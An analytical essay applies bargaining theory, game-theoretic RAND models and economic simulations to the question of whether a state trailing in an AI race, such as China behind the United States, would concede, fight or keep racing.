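# Would a state that is losing an AI race concede? The conditions and the historical analogies

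## What it would mean to concede an AI race

An AI race is a contest between states, and between the companies based in them, to build the most capable artificial intelligence first. The state with the best AI at a given time is the leader, and the rival trying to catch up is the trailing state. A trailing state that sees the gap widening can attack, sabotage the leader's work, keep racing, bargain or concede. Some well-known plans for winning the race depend on the trailing state conceding, although that seems the least likely of these responses.

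The choice has already come up on a small scale. In April 2026 the American company Anthropic previewed Mythos, a model that finds software flaws through which an attacker could break in. Anthropic said it had found "thousands" of major flaws in operating systems, web browsers and other programs. In June Washington ordered the company to suspend exports of a less powerful version. According to AsiaOne's *China's 360 says it has developed tools to match Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Zhou Hongyi, founder of the Chinese cybersecurity firm 360, then warned a Beijing conference of "one-way transparency", in which Americans could scan critical systems for weaknesses while Chinese companies had nothing comparable. In September China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, named Mythos and an OpenAI model as signs of a growing risk to the country's infrastructure. *China spy chief points at US AI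 models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) notes that Chen did not allege that anyone had used either model against China.

In late 2026 the United States leads China in AI. In the spring, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) estimated that a leading Chinese model was about eight months behind. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, also describes a gap that is closing but still there.

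### What the leader would have

Frontier AI means the most capable models at a given time. Building them takes compute, the chips and data centres that train and run AI. Anthropic, which has a commercial stake in the matter, calls compute the most important ingredient. According to the research group Epoch AI, a developer that is short of compute runs fewer experiments, builds smaller models and serves fewer users. In one year, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese firms Minimax and Zhipu combined. A developer can make up some of the difference by using its chips more efficiently, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did when it came close to OpenAI on some tests with a fraction of the training compute. Compute also matters to any deal between rivals, because chips and data centres are physical things that an inspector can count.

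Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is less capable, roughly matching people at most such work. A first-mover advantage is the benefit of having such technology before others do. This advantage may fade as rivals copy the technology, or grow if the leader's AI helps build still better AI. American policy has leaned towards the view that it would grow. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the Biden administration's restrictions on chip sales to China partly to a belief that the first country to reach AGI would gain irreversible dominance.

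In the extreme case, the leader would gain what the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, named a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology and other resources "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) defines the term as the ability to get one's way across every lever of power and to keep that position indefinitely. Patell and Guest doubt that AI can provide such an advantage, because a rival with nuclear weapons can retaliate and the leader would have to reduce the expected damage to a level it could bear.

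Much smaller leads are easier to imagine, but they give a state less power over its rivals than one might think. In an essay for the research group Convergence Analysis, Mateusz points to North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal whose few inhabitants have Stone Age tools and have driven off every attempt at contact. The comparison is strange, and Mateusz acknowledges that nobody has much to gain from subduing the island. But it illustrates the difference between being far more powerful than someone and being able to make them do what you want without sacrificing more than you are willing to.

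Conceding only makes sense between two extremes, because a leader with complete domination would not need its rival's consent, and a rival only a few weeks behind has nothing to concede. The hard cases are when the leader has a large lead that falls short of domination, and when the trailing state believes that the leader will achieve domination but has not yet done so.

### Three responses to a rival's AI

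In 2022, AI policy researcher Haydn Belfield called that period the "rival AI deployment problem". A state has highly convincing evidence that a rival will probably (Belfield puts the chance at over 75%) be able to deploy advanced AI within two years, and it fears for its values or interests if that happens. Belfield describes three ways the state could respond.

A losing state can acquiesce, which means accepting that the rival will deploy its AI system and doing little beyond trying to persuade it not to. Acquiescence carries no risk of war, but it leaves the rival to decide alone how carefully to test the system, what to use it for and whose values to entrench.

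The losing state can seek an agreement before deployment. Belfield imagines a treaty with two main clauses. One would forbid deployment until the developers had proved that the system was aligned, meaning that it pursues the goals they intend. Almost everyone could sign that if there were a clear standard of proof. The other clause would settle what the AI is for, which is harder. Cancer research is easy to agree on, but fundamental physics might lead to new weapons, and even preventing global catastrophes could involve surveillance that other states would resent. Both clauses also face the commitment problem, the difficulty of striking a bargain when one side will later be strong enough to break it. Belfield suggests inspections of data centres, advance notice of large training runs, and hardware that will not start without both states' permission, but it is doubtful whether any of this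 would reassure a rival enough.

The losing state can instead threaten coercion, escalating from sanctions to clandestine operations to military strikes. Belfield's model is the long campaign against Iran's nuclear programme. The clandestine options include stealing the AI and deploying it first. Sanctions and sabotage tend to delay a determined state rather than stop it, and the attacker may be tempted to go further after each failure. Belfield favours the agreement as the least bad of the three options.

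This picture rests on four assumptions, some of which have held up better than others. Belfield assumed that a single AGI system would be deployed suddenly, though he thought a gradual arrival more plausible. If AGI arrives gradually, no single date forces the trailing state to make a decision, and a government can slip into second place without ever choosing to. He also assumed that states, rather than companies, would be in charge. Mythos belongs to a company, but the export order showed that the US government can direct what the company does with it. Rivals may not distinguish between company and state anyway. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military analysts treated the abilities of Google DeepMind, which made the Go-playing program AlphaGo, as an extension of American state power.

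The next assumption was that some governments would feel threatened. In 2022 Belfield wrote that almost no policymakers were worried about advanced AI, but that is no longer true of China's security ministry. The last assumption was that each state knows how far its rival has got. Belfield lists reasons to doubt this. The United States was surprised by how soon the Soviet Union had an atomic bomb, overestimated how close Nazi Germany was to one, believed in a Soviet missile lead that did not exist, and missed a huge Soviet biological weapons programme. A state can hide an AI project in data centres that are busy with other work. A government will not concede if it does not know it is losing, and it may act rashly if it wrongly believes its rival is about to win.

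Belfield expects smaller countries, but not great powers, to acquiesce. Major states rarely tolerate a perceived threat to their security, economy or status, and often overreact to one. Belfield cites as evidence the political scientist Graham Allison, who examined 16 historical challenges to a dominant power and counted 12 that ended in war.

Belfield counters this with a list of great powers that did stand aside. The Soviet Union accepted its dissolution between 1989 and 1991 without a major war. Britain, France and the Netherlands gave up their empires, in many cases without a major war, and Britain let the United States take over as the leading power. The United States did not bomb the Soviet Union to stop it from acquiring atomic and then thermonuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union tolerated decades of American research into missile defence.

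Few of these cases resemble an AI race, and none involves a state accepting a hostile rival's acquisition of a weapon that could defeat it. The colonial powers were withdrawing from territories they ruled, not yielding to a competitor with better technology. Britain gave way to an ally. In the nuclear case, the leading state held back while the trailing state caught up, so the example is little evidence of how a losing state would behave. Missile defence comes closest, since a working shield would have undercut the Soviet deterrent, but Belfield adds that Moscow may have stayed calm because the system did not work after 40 years and $40 billion.

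The three responses also leave out continuing to race, which is the obvious course for a state that thinks it has time. 360 did this in 2026 by building its own tool for finding vulnerabilities, which Zhou presented as "China's version of Mythos". He said it had found 3,432 vulnerabilities, 105 of which the Chinese authorities had confirmed.

### What the winner would do next

The leader also has a problem if the trailing state keeps racing. In *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, Gwern (2024) challenges advocates of racing to say what the United States would do if it reached AGI a year or two before China. Beijing would then know that AGI is possible, know part of the method and have a reason to hurry. The United States would have millions of AGIs to itself for perhaps a year, and would have to do something with them before China's own systems started work.

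Gwern considers four options for the winner of an AI race. It could hack Chinese AI programmes on a massive scale, stopping just short of nuclear war. It could ask the United Nations to ban rival AGIs and approve air strikes on the Chinese mainland. It could buy China off by sharing or licensing the technology. Or it could do nothing and enjoy a year of economic growth above 10%. The violent options might preserve the lead, but Gwern does not believe a government would carry them out. Doing nothing lets the rival catch up, which makes it hard to say what purpose the race served. Asking the AGIs for a better plan would not help if the winner has already refused to carry out every plan that would work.

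The historical parallel is the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb. Its leaders continued after it was clear that neither Germany nor Japan had a serious rival project, and their success guaranteed that the Soviet Union would want a bomb as well. The mathematician John von Neumann favoured attacking Moscow before it could build one. Gwern notes that this was at least a plan for keeping the monopoly, but it was never going to happen. Mateusz adds that the United States did not strike Moscow in the 1950s or Pyongyang in the early 2000s, and concludes that a lead nobody is willing to use is not worth racing for.

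The challenge is a good one, but it assumes that the lead is short and will stay short. Many advocates of racing think AI will take over the work of improving AI, so that a year's head start grows until the rival cannot close it. Mateusz replies that nobody knows what conditions such a feedback loop needs or where it would stop. That is fair, but the same uncertainty counts against confident predictions of a short lead. Even a temporary lead can be useful, for example by giving defenders time to repair their software before an enemy has an equivalent of Mythos.

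Gwern's list leaves out the possibility that the rival decides to stop. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed what he calls an "entente strategy", in which a coalition of democracies gains a clear lead, cuts its adversaries off from chips, and offers to share the benefits of AI with countries that support it. Amodei hopes that even the worst adversaries will eventually find that they do better by giving up the competition than by fighting a superior opponent. This answers "then what?" only if the adversary agrees, and the terms it would be agreeing to vary a great deal.

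### Five steps of concession

Concession here means a trailing state's decision to stop competing for the lead. A state can concede to different degrees, and each step requires it to give up more than the one before.

1. Following at a distance: the state gives up being first but goes on building what the leader has shown to work.
2. Leaving the frontier unilaterally: it stops trying to build the most advanced systems, promises nothing and can change its mind.
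3. Accepting a formal cap: it binds itself, by treaty or public undertaking, not to go beyond a certain level.
4. Accepting inspected limits: it lets outsiders check that it is keeping to the cap.
5. Surrendering political control: it lets the leader decide who governs it, or how.

All five concern what the trailing state gives up, whereas acquiescence concerns what it lets the leader do. A state can therefore acquiesce in a rival's deployment and still race as hard as before. A state can also trail without conceding. Until it gets more chips, a state held back by a shortage may look exactly like one that has chosen to follow. How far along this scale a rival would go is central to both Leopold Aschenbrenner's proposed bargain with China and Steven Adler's writing on yielding.

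A state that accepts one step toward conceding need not take the next. Zhou told the Beijing conference that Chinese models still had "a 20 per cent-30 per cent gap in base capability", and that 360 would not copy the American reliance on the strongest models and chips, which amounts to following at a distance. But Shen's *Mutually assured disruption* (2026) reports that he described Mythos as a "cyber nuclear weapon", and he said that such a weapon "cannot be held only by others". He would accept second place but would not stop competing. Zhou was selling a product, and he belongs to China's top political advisory body rather than its government, but his position is coherent. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes a similar national strategy, which some observers call "fast follow". Under this strategy, China works to catch up in chip production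 and relies on its strength in putting AI to use.

A state that follows in AI can depend on the leader for part of its capability. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) divides Chinese capability into a homegrown part and a part derived from the United States through smuggled chips, espionage and distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs). The larger the derived part, the more a follower's position depends on what the leader publishes, sells or fails to guard.

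A state that left the frontier might still contest the lead by other means. China Books Review's *Before parity* suggests that if Beijing doubted its control over frontier models, it might build good-enough AI into everything from barracks to factories while trying to stop the United States from turning better models into practical advantage. A state may also stop voluntarily without being willing to bind itself. The United States halted its explosive nuclear tests in 1992, but in 1999 the Senate rejected the treaty that would have made the halt permanent.

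The difference between accepting a limit and accepting inspections of it slowed arms control for much of the Cold War. In 1972 the Soviet Union accepted ceilings on its missile launchers but no inspectors on its soil, so each side counted the other's launchers by satellite. The same year it signed the convention banning biological weapons, which had no inspections at all, and then ran a secret weapons programme that Western intelligence missed. AI looks more like the second case, because satellite images can show where a data centre is and help estimate how much power it draws, but cannot show what the chips are computing.

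Iraq shows how far apart the last two steps can be. In November 2002 Saddam Hussein let United Nations weapons inspectors back into the country. In March 2003 the United States demanded that he leave within 48 hours, and he refused even though an invasion force was waiting across the border. Mateusz groups the war that followed with Vietnam and Afghanistan as cases in which the United States was stronger than its opponents by every measure but failed to achieve its political goals.

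## The trailing state's choice between fighting, racing on and conceding

Saddam Hussein lost power after refusing to leave, and the United States lost far more by invading than it would have if he had left. Both sides would have done better to reach the same result without a war. *Rationalist Explanations for War*, by the political scientist James Fearon (1995), made this the standard puzzle about war. Fighting destroys things of value, so two governments that know this should be able to find a settlement they both prefer, and anyone explaining a war has to say what stopped them. By the same reasoning, there should be terms on which a state trailing in an AI race would rather concede than fight, but it has to believe that the leader will keep to them.

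### Why a bargain should exist

Fearon imagines two players dividing $100. They can agree on a split, or each can pay $20 to fight, with an even chance of winning all of it. Fighting is worth $30 to each of them (half of $100, less $20), so every split from $31 to $69 leaves both better off than a war. More generally, if one side would win a war with probability p, both sides prefer a settlement to war when that side's share is between p minus its own cost of war and p plus the other side's cost. This range widens as war becomes more costly. Between nuclear powers it is very wide, and includes settlements that are terrible for the weaker side but still better than annihilation.

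Bargains can still fail because each side has private information about its own strength and a reason to mislead the other. If both players in the $100 game feel sure of winning, each values a fight at $80 and no split will satisfy both. States could easily disagree in this way about their strength in AI. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that a state might enter a confrontation unaware that a cyberattack had already compromised its systems. A trailing state also has a reason to exaggerate how close behind it is, because a rival that might soon catch up can ask for better terms.

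Better information about a rival's aims does not always prevent war. In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), Robert Powell argues that Britain went to war in 1939 after it became more certain about Hitler's aims and concluded that it would rather fight him than satisfy him. A trailing state that became certain the leading state meant to dominate it would likewise have less reason to concede.

### How a shift in power destroys the bargain

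The deeper difficulty is the commitment problem, since no court can hold the leader to today's terms once it is strong enough to demand more. In Fearon's model, a rising state makes a demand in each period, and a declining state either accepts it or fights. In an AI race the leader is the rising state. The trailing state is declining even if its own models get better every month, because what matters is relative power. Preventive war, meaning war begun to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, is the trailing state's better option when

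δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

where:

- p₁ is the leader's chance of winning a war today;
- p₂ is its chance of winning a war later, after its power has grown;
- δ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight a state gives to the next period relative to the present one;
- c is the trailing state's cost of war, on a scale where holding everything in dispute for one period is worth 1.

The left side measures how much the leader's power is about to grow, and the right side measures how much the war would hurt. Fearon derives the condition by supposing that the leader gives the trailing state everything in dispute today. Even that may not make up for what the leader will be able to take later.

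In this model both states know each other's strength and motives, and neither needs to be especially greedy. The declining state attacks because "it fears the peace it will have to accept" once the rival is stronger, not because it expects an invasion. Fearon's example is 1914, when German leaders worried about Russia's growing army. Russia might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans, but nobody could have enforced that promise once Russia was stronger. Fearon thinks this fear made German leaders more willing to risk war, but does not think it caused the First World War by itself.

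Powell shows that the speed of the shift matters as much as its size. Bargaining breaks down when power shifts by more in a single period than the surplus from avoiding war. If the shift is slow, the rising state can appease its rival with a series of concessions, each small enough that it will still be willing to make it when the time comes. A lead in AI that widened over decades would leave time for this, but an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly builds better AI, would not. Rendall and colleagues think preventive war would be most likely if a rival could see such an explosion under way.

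Powell also treats the cost of war differently. In Fearon's formula, a very patient state (δ close to 1) gives the cost of war little weight because it compares a one-time loss with an endless future. Powell assumes that war permanently destroys a fraction d of what the states are fighting over. A patient state then attacks only if its chance of victory is about to fall by more than d/(1 − d). If war would destroy half of everything, that threshold is 1, and no shift in power is large enough to justify fighting. This is a strong argument against preventive war between nuclear powers, even if an attack could stop an AI project. But it applies only when a government deliberately chooses such a destructive war, not when it launches a limited strike that it wrongly expects to stay limited.

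A concession can shift the balance of power. In 1939 the Soviet Union asked Finland for some tiny islands near Leningrad. The Finns refused, partly because they expected Stalin to use the islands to press for more, and the Winter War followed. A state that gave up its frontier AI programme would surrender something far more useful than those islands. Powell describes a later model of Fearon's in which the thing that shifts the balance can be finely divided. The stronger side takes it in slices, each just small enough that the weaker side accepts the loss rather than fight. Compute comes in countable units, so a trailing state could lose its position this way without fighting ever seeming worthwhile.

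*War Is in the Error Term*, a reply to Fearon, argues that his conditions are necessary but not sufficient for war, and that chance partly determines whether a particular dispute ends in war. The formulas are therefore more useful for seeing which changes would make a trailing state more willing to concede than for predicting war.

### An invented example

The numbers in this example are made up, and only their order matters. A leader and a trailing state have 1 to divide in each of two periods, today and later. The trailing state holds 0.4 today. If it fights now, it can expect 0.4 in each period but loses 0.15 of that to the war each time. If it races on, it keeps its 0.4 today, has a 20% chance of holding 0.5 later, and uses up 0.05 in the effort. If it concedes, it keeps 0.4 today, and what it gets later depends on the leader.

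| The trailing state's choice | Today | Later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fight now | 0.4 − 0.15 | 0.4 − 0.15 | 0.50 |
| Race on | 0.4 | 20% of 0.5, less 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Concede without a guarantee | 0.4 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Concede with a credible guarantee of 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.70 |
| Fight now, if war costs 0.6 per period | 0.4 − 0.6 | 0.4 − 0.6 | −0.40 |

Without a guarantee, the trailing state fights. Conceding is its worst option because the leader can later take everything. This assumes the worst case, since a leader whose advantage fell short of domination would have to leave its rival something. If the leader credibly promises the trailing state 0.3, conceding becomes the trailing state's best option. The leader also gains from this deal, collecting 1.30 over the two periods instead of at most 1.20 from a war. But the trailing state knows that the leader could collect 1.60 by breaking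 the promise.

If the loss from war rises to 0.6 per period, fighting becomes by far the worst option, but the trailing state still races on rather than conceding, because racing on is worth 0.45 to it and conceding is worth 0.40. Deterring war does not make the trailing state concede, because it objects to what would happen to it after conceding, and the threat of a terrible war does not change that.

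A guarantee does, even if it is not certain to hold. If the trailing state puts the chance that the leader will keep its promise at q, conceding is worth 0.4 + 0.3q. That is better than racing on if q is above one-sixth, but better than fighting, at the original cost of war, only if q is above one-third. Deterrence therefore halves the trust that concession requires but does not eliminate the need for it.

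A state might also concede without any guarantee if it thought the race was hopeless. Once war is out of the question, the trailing state in the example gives up if its chance of catching up falls below 10%, because the expected gain no longer justifies the effort. But making a race hopeless is risky while war is still an option. At the original cost of war, a state with a 35% chance of catching up would rather race than fight. Export controls that cut its chance to 20% would make fighting the better choice.

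The expense of competing can push a state toward either war or concession. Powell describes governments that could deter an enemy indefinitely but find doing so such a burden that they consider going to war to end it. In 1953 President Eisenhower worried that the cost of permanently deterring the Soviet Union would "either drive us to war—or into some form of dictatorial government". A trailing state facing ruinous bills for chips and power stations has the same reason to want the race over, and if it cannot win a war, conceding is the cheaper way to end the race.

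The leader's promise is harder to believe in practice than in the example. Patell and Guest argue that a penalty that looks large today may look trivial to a state that AI has made vastly richer and stronger. They add that intentions can change, because new officials take over or power changes the people who hold it, whereas motives in Fearon's model stay fixed. They also doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary if the United States gained from it.

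A real trailing state, however, would be less certain of its fate than the one in the example. It might doubt that AI can give any state dominance, that the leader will achieve it, or that the leader would use such power to destroy it. It might also expect to catch up eventually, so the guarantee would only have to last until then. Patell and Guest conclude that under such uncertainty, modest reassurance could be enough to avert a preventive war. Persuading a state to stop racing is harder, since a government that doubts the leader will ever dominate it has less reason to give up.

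### Rulers, factions and national pride

The analysis so far assumes that the trailing state acts like one person weighing gains and losses. Fearon makes this assumption deliberately, though he considers it very important in practice that some leaders enjoy the benefits of war while soldiers and citizens suffer the losses.

Powell models how the wish to stay in power can lead to war. In his model, a state contains a ruling faction and a rival faction, and whoever rules takes the larger share of the country's wealth. If the rulers are more likely to keep power by fighting and winning than by settling, they may choose war even though a settlement would leave the country richer, because they prefer a large share of a smaller total. The rival faction could promise to look after them if they settled, but would have no reason to keep its word after taking over. Powell draws here on research by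 Chiozza and Goemans into how war affects leaders' careers.

In this model, war is more tempting when victory is likely, losses from fighting are small and office is lucrative. A state that is behind in AI and faces a nuclear-armed leader can expect victory to be difficult and losses to be heavy. Its rulers' fear of losing power is therefore more likely to keep them racing than to make them attack, since racing lets a government look defiant at little immediate risk. That fear also affects what a guarantee has to cover, because a promise to respect the country's borders does little for rulers who expect their own generals or party to remove them for conceding.

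Public opinion also narrows the available bargains. Fearon notes that princes once bought, sold and partitioned land, and that nationalism made such trades much harder for later leaders. A government that has told its people that AI leadership is the nation's destiny has similarly made it harder for itself to bargain over AI.

Status, a state's standing in the eyes of others, is hard to bargain over because two states cannot both be first. Powell discusses related work on disputes over prizes that seem indivisible. Hassner finds that people often see sacred places this way, and that disputed territory looks less divisible the longer the dispute lasts. Goddard argues that territory becomes indivisible because of how the parties justify their claims. If so, speeches about winning the AI race may make second place harder to accept.

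Powell argues that an indivisible prize cannot explain a war. The two sides could hold a lottery with the same odds as the war and avoid the losses of fighting, so a deal fails because the loser would not honour the result. The logic is sound, but governments do not settle questions of rank by lottery. Fearon remarks that when France and Prussia fell out over the Spanish throne, surely nobody thought of having the two candidates take turns.

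The invented example can also include status. Once war is ruled out, conceding with a guarantee is worth 0.25 more than racing on, so a state that counts the humiliation of conceding as a loss of more than 0.25 will race on, however much it trusts the leader. The form of concession therefore matters. A government can present following at a distance as its own strategy, but it will find foreign inspectors in its data centres much harder to explain.

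### When both states fear the technology

A trailing state may also hold back because it fears the AI itself. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a RAND study, models two equally placed countries that each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that neglects safety. The country that reaches AGI first receives a payoff A, and the other receives a smaller payoff B from adopting the technology later. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x, below one-half. If either accelerates, both suffer harm k from dangers such as misuse or loss of control.

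The outcome depends on whether

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > k

The left side is what a country gains by accelerating alone, which is the extra chance of being first multiplied by the advantage of being first. If this gain exceeds the danger k, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by accelerating whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual restraint. If the danger is greater, mutual restraint becomes an equilibrium because neither country gains by abandoning it alone. Mutual acceleration is also an equilibrium, so two countries that agree about the danger can still race because neither trusts the other to hold back.

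In this model, a state never gains by conceding unilaterally. If the rival is going to accelerate anyway, both countries face the danger regardless, so k does not affect the choice and speeding up is always better. This follows from the assumption that one reckless country creates as much danger as two. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the strategies would change if two were more dangerous than one. A trailing state could then make itself safer by stopping, even without a deal.

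The model's result also depends heavily on the assumption that one country wins the race. The second country still gets B, so the model is not strictly winner-takes-all, but the closer B is to zero, the larger the advantage of being first and the greater the danger must be before restraint is stable. If a fast follower ends up almost as well off as the leader, A − B is tiny and even a small shared danger is enough. The game also ends when AGI arrives, so the loser cannot catch up and the winner is never punished for breaking a promise. If a lead in AI would be brief, restraint should therefore be easier than the prisoner's dilemma suggests.

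Abraham and colleagues also consider a version in which the countries choose again in every round until AGI arrives. Restraint is easier to sustain if AGI seems far off, if careful development brings large benefits in the meantime, and if each country can detect the other's acceleration and respond by accelerating too. It should therefore become harder to sustain as AGI gets closer. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also written for RAND, adds risks that accumulate along the way, which could give states a reason to cooperate.

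*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race to superintelligence is a problem of trust, not a prisoner's dilemma. It holds that superintelligence is so dangerous that a state would choose not to build it if it believed its rival would not build it either. Fearon was sceptical of this kind of explanation for war. He thought it far-fetched that two states would fail to reach an outcome they both preferred if coordination were the only problem, since they could solve it by talking. The AI race has continued, which suggests that the governments either do not yet consider the danger great enough or cannot check what each other is doing.

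*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) gives one country a head start, which makes it a better model of a leader and a trailing state than one with two equally placed countries. It also assumes that the harm from losing control of AI can exceed the benefit of winning. Two of the seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. The model assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, based on surveys of AI researchers. If governments consider a catastrophe bad enough, both pause, and the trailing state does so even if its rival races. If they consider it less serious, both race, especially when they are nearly level. Between these extremes, in some cases each will pause only if it trusts the other to pause too.

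In some cases, the leader pauses while the trailing state races, which Roussel and colleagues call "Subversion". The leader is confident enough of its position to slow down for safety, while its rival sees a chance to overtake and fears losing more than it fears an accident. A larger lead can therefore make the leader more willing to pause without making the trailing state more willing to do so.

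## Whether the lead would look permanent

A trailing state's willingness to concede depends more on whether it expects to catch up than on how far behind it is. With war ruled out, the state in the invented example conceded only when its chance of catching up fell below 10%.

Technological leads have usually faded. Britain tried to keep its industrial machinery to itself, but other countries acquired it. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, by the RAND economist Tobias Sytsma (2026), examines what would have to be true for AI to break this pattern. Sytsma defines a decisive economic advantage as a lead that widens through economic feedback until the follower cannot close it. This is an economic counterpart to Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage, but it does not imply that the leader could coerce its rival.

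### How a lead could feed on itself

Sytsma's model has a leader and a follower, which can be countries or blocs, and tracks four gaps between them:

- technology (x): how much better the leader's AI is;
- deployment (z): how much more its economy uses AI;
- hardware (h): how much more capacity it has to run AI, including chips, data centres and energy;
- capital (k): how much more it has of other productive assets, such as factories.

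The gaps are on a logarithmic scale, so 0 means parity and 0.7 means the leader has about twice as much. Together they produce a gap in income per person, y = 0.3k + 0.7(x + z).

The gaps tend to shrink as the follower copies, buys and builds, but they can also feed one another. Companies that use AI widely learn from the experience and improve it, better AI is worth using in more places, and a richer economy can buy more hardware. Once the leader's initial head start has worn off, and as long as hardware is plentiful, the gaps change each year by:

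- technology: βz − ax
- deployment: ρx − bz
- hardware: μy − ch

Here a, b and c are the rates at which the gaps decay. β is the strength of learning from deployment, ρ is how strongly better AI encourages deployment, and μ is how strongly extra income feeds into hardware. If a is 0.14, a technology gap halves in about five years. If a is negative, the gap grows by itself, which is how Sytsma represents an intelligence explosion.

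A lead can also grow without an intelligence explosion. Technology and deployment form what Sytsma calls a development flywheel when

βρ > ab

The left side measures how strongly the two gaps reinforce each other, and the right side measures how quickly they fade. If the condition holds, even a tiny lead grows, even though the technology keeps leaking to the follower.

An economy cannot run more AI than its hardware allows, however, and a growing lead in deployment soon reaches that limit. What matters then is how fast the leader turns its income into hardware. If other capital adjusts quickly, the lead keeps growing when

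βμ > a(c − μ)

Sytsma uses the term "hardware moat" for the leader's advantage in a chip shortage. The shortage slows both sides at first, but the leader earns more and can build enough to overcome it sooner.

How fast other capital adjusts affects the timing. In the fast version of the model, investment follows productivity immediately. In the slow version, it builds up gradually through saving, which gives the follower more time but cannot stop a feedback loop that has already started.

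Sytsma illustrates the model with several archetypes, each a set of values that represents one view of how AI will develop. The table applies both conditions to three of them.

| Archetype | βρ | ab | βμ | a(c − μ) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling wall | 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005 | 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625 | 0.0005 | 0.06 | Gap closes |
| Stable gap | 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 | 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.0225 | 0.01 | 0.015 | Gap persists but stays limited |
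| Development flywheel | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 | 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.02 | Gap runs away |

The scaling wall fails both conditions, and the development flywheel meets both easily. The stable gap meets only the flywheel condition. Its lead would grow without limit if chips were unlimited, but its hardware investment is too weak to keep up, so the lead stays limited. Hardware also slows the development flywheel. With unlimited chips, its gaps would eventually double about once a year, but when hardware is short, they take four or five years to double.

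### What the simulations found

Nobody knows the true values of these parameters, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The leader had a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, capital adjusted fast or slowly, and each run covered 20 years. The table shows how often the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's.

| Length of head start | Fast capital | Slow capital |
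|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 45.8% | 38.8% |
| 6 months | 52.8% | 44.8% |
| 12 months | 56.6% | 45.6% |
| 24 months | 62.0% | 58.4% |

A 100-fold gap is extreme. To reach it from parity in 20 years, the leader would have to outgrow the follower by about 26 percentage points a year. If the leader then spent a tenth of its income on hardware, its annual hardware spending would be ten times the follower's entire output.

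A longer head start made extreme gaps more common but hardly changed whether the gap widened or closed. In every version, 20% to 24% of runs had conditions under which the lead fades. In the remaining runs, the gap was on course to widen but had not reached 100-fold by year 20, and the leader was on average only about 30% richer.

Self-improving AI occurred in 96% of the runs that reached a 100-fold gap. The hardware moat accounted for 80 runs and the development flywheel for two. The flywheel is rare because a lead that starts with it usually runs short of hardware, and reinvestment then takes over. A summary of the study, also titled *Decisive Economic Advantage*, gives a median time to a 100-fold gap of about 10 years with an intelligence explosion and 14.5 years without one.

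About half of all runs ended in extreme dominance, but this is weaker evidence about the real world than it seems, because it depends on the inputs Sytsma chose. He drew the rate at which the technology gap grows on its own uniformly from −0.30 to 0.50, so about five-eighths of the runs assumed that AI improves itself, which in this model is enough to make a lead grow. Of the roughly 1,500 runs without that assumption, only 82, or about one in 18, reached a 100-fold lead. The upper limit of 0.50 is also a rough guess, which assumes that automating AI research would make software progress four times as fast, that half of this progress would matter, and that a quarter of the gain would stay with the leader. A government that doubts AI will improve itself can therefore read the same study as a reason to stay in the race.

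Sytsma also tested what the follower could do once the leader was five times as rich. One policy, "full-stack denial", slows the leader's AI progress and makes its hardware harder to expand. The medium version weakens both learning from deployment and reinvestment in hardware by 20%. In runs with an intelligence explosion, the strongest version prevented a 100-fold gap by year 20 only 11.5% of the time, and the weakest 3%. Without an intelligence explosion, the strongest version worked 92.8% of the time and the weakest 30.1%, although these figures rest on only about 80 runs. A milder policy, "ecosystem containment", is meant to keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets. It almost never worked in runs with an intelligence explosion, and at most 19.3% of the time in runs without one.

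Acting earlier helped the follower. In an intelligence explosion, strong denial prevented the extreme gap about a quarter of the time if the follower began while the gap was still small. The timing of strong denial mattered less when AI did not improve itself.

These results describe what would happen if the follower could impose such a policy, but it may not be able to. Sytsma's real-world example of denial is tight controls on advanced chips and supply chains. But in 2026 the United States, the leader, restricts chip sales to China, so China would need some other way to slow American progress.

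Sytsma acknowledges several other limits. The main version of the model assumes that AI can replace human labour completely, though Sytsma shows that a decisive advantage is possible without this. It also assumes that AI does what its operators want, and leaves out alliances and other countries. The strength of each feedback is fixed, but if catching up became easier as the gap widened, some leads that grow without limit in the model would instead settle at a large but finite gap. The model also ignores trade in AI products. Sytsma notes that a follower able to buy from the leader might have less reason to develop its own AI. This is one of the more plausible ways for a state to drift into conceding.

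### How leads in AI leak away

One argument against a permanent lead is that knowledge about AI spreads easily. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, argue that racing ahead can speed up a rival, because each success shows the rival what works. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering. The company kept its methods secret, but the release showed that the approach worked. DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months later.

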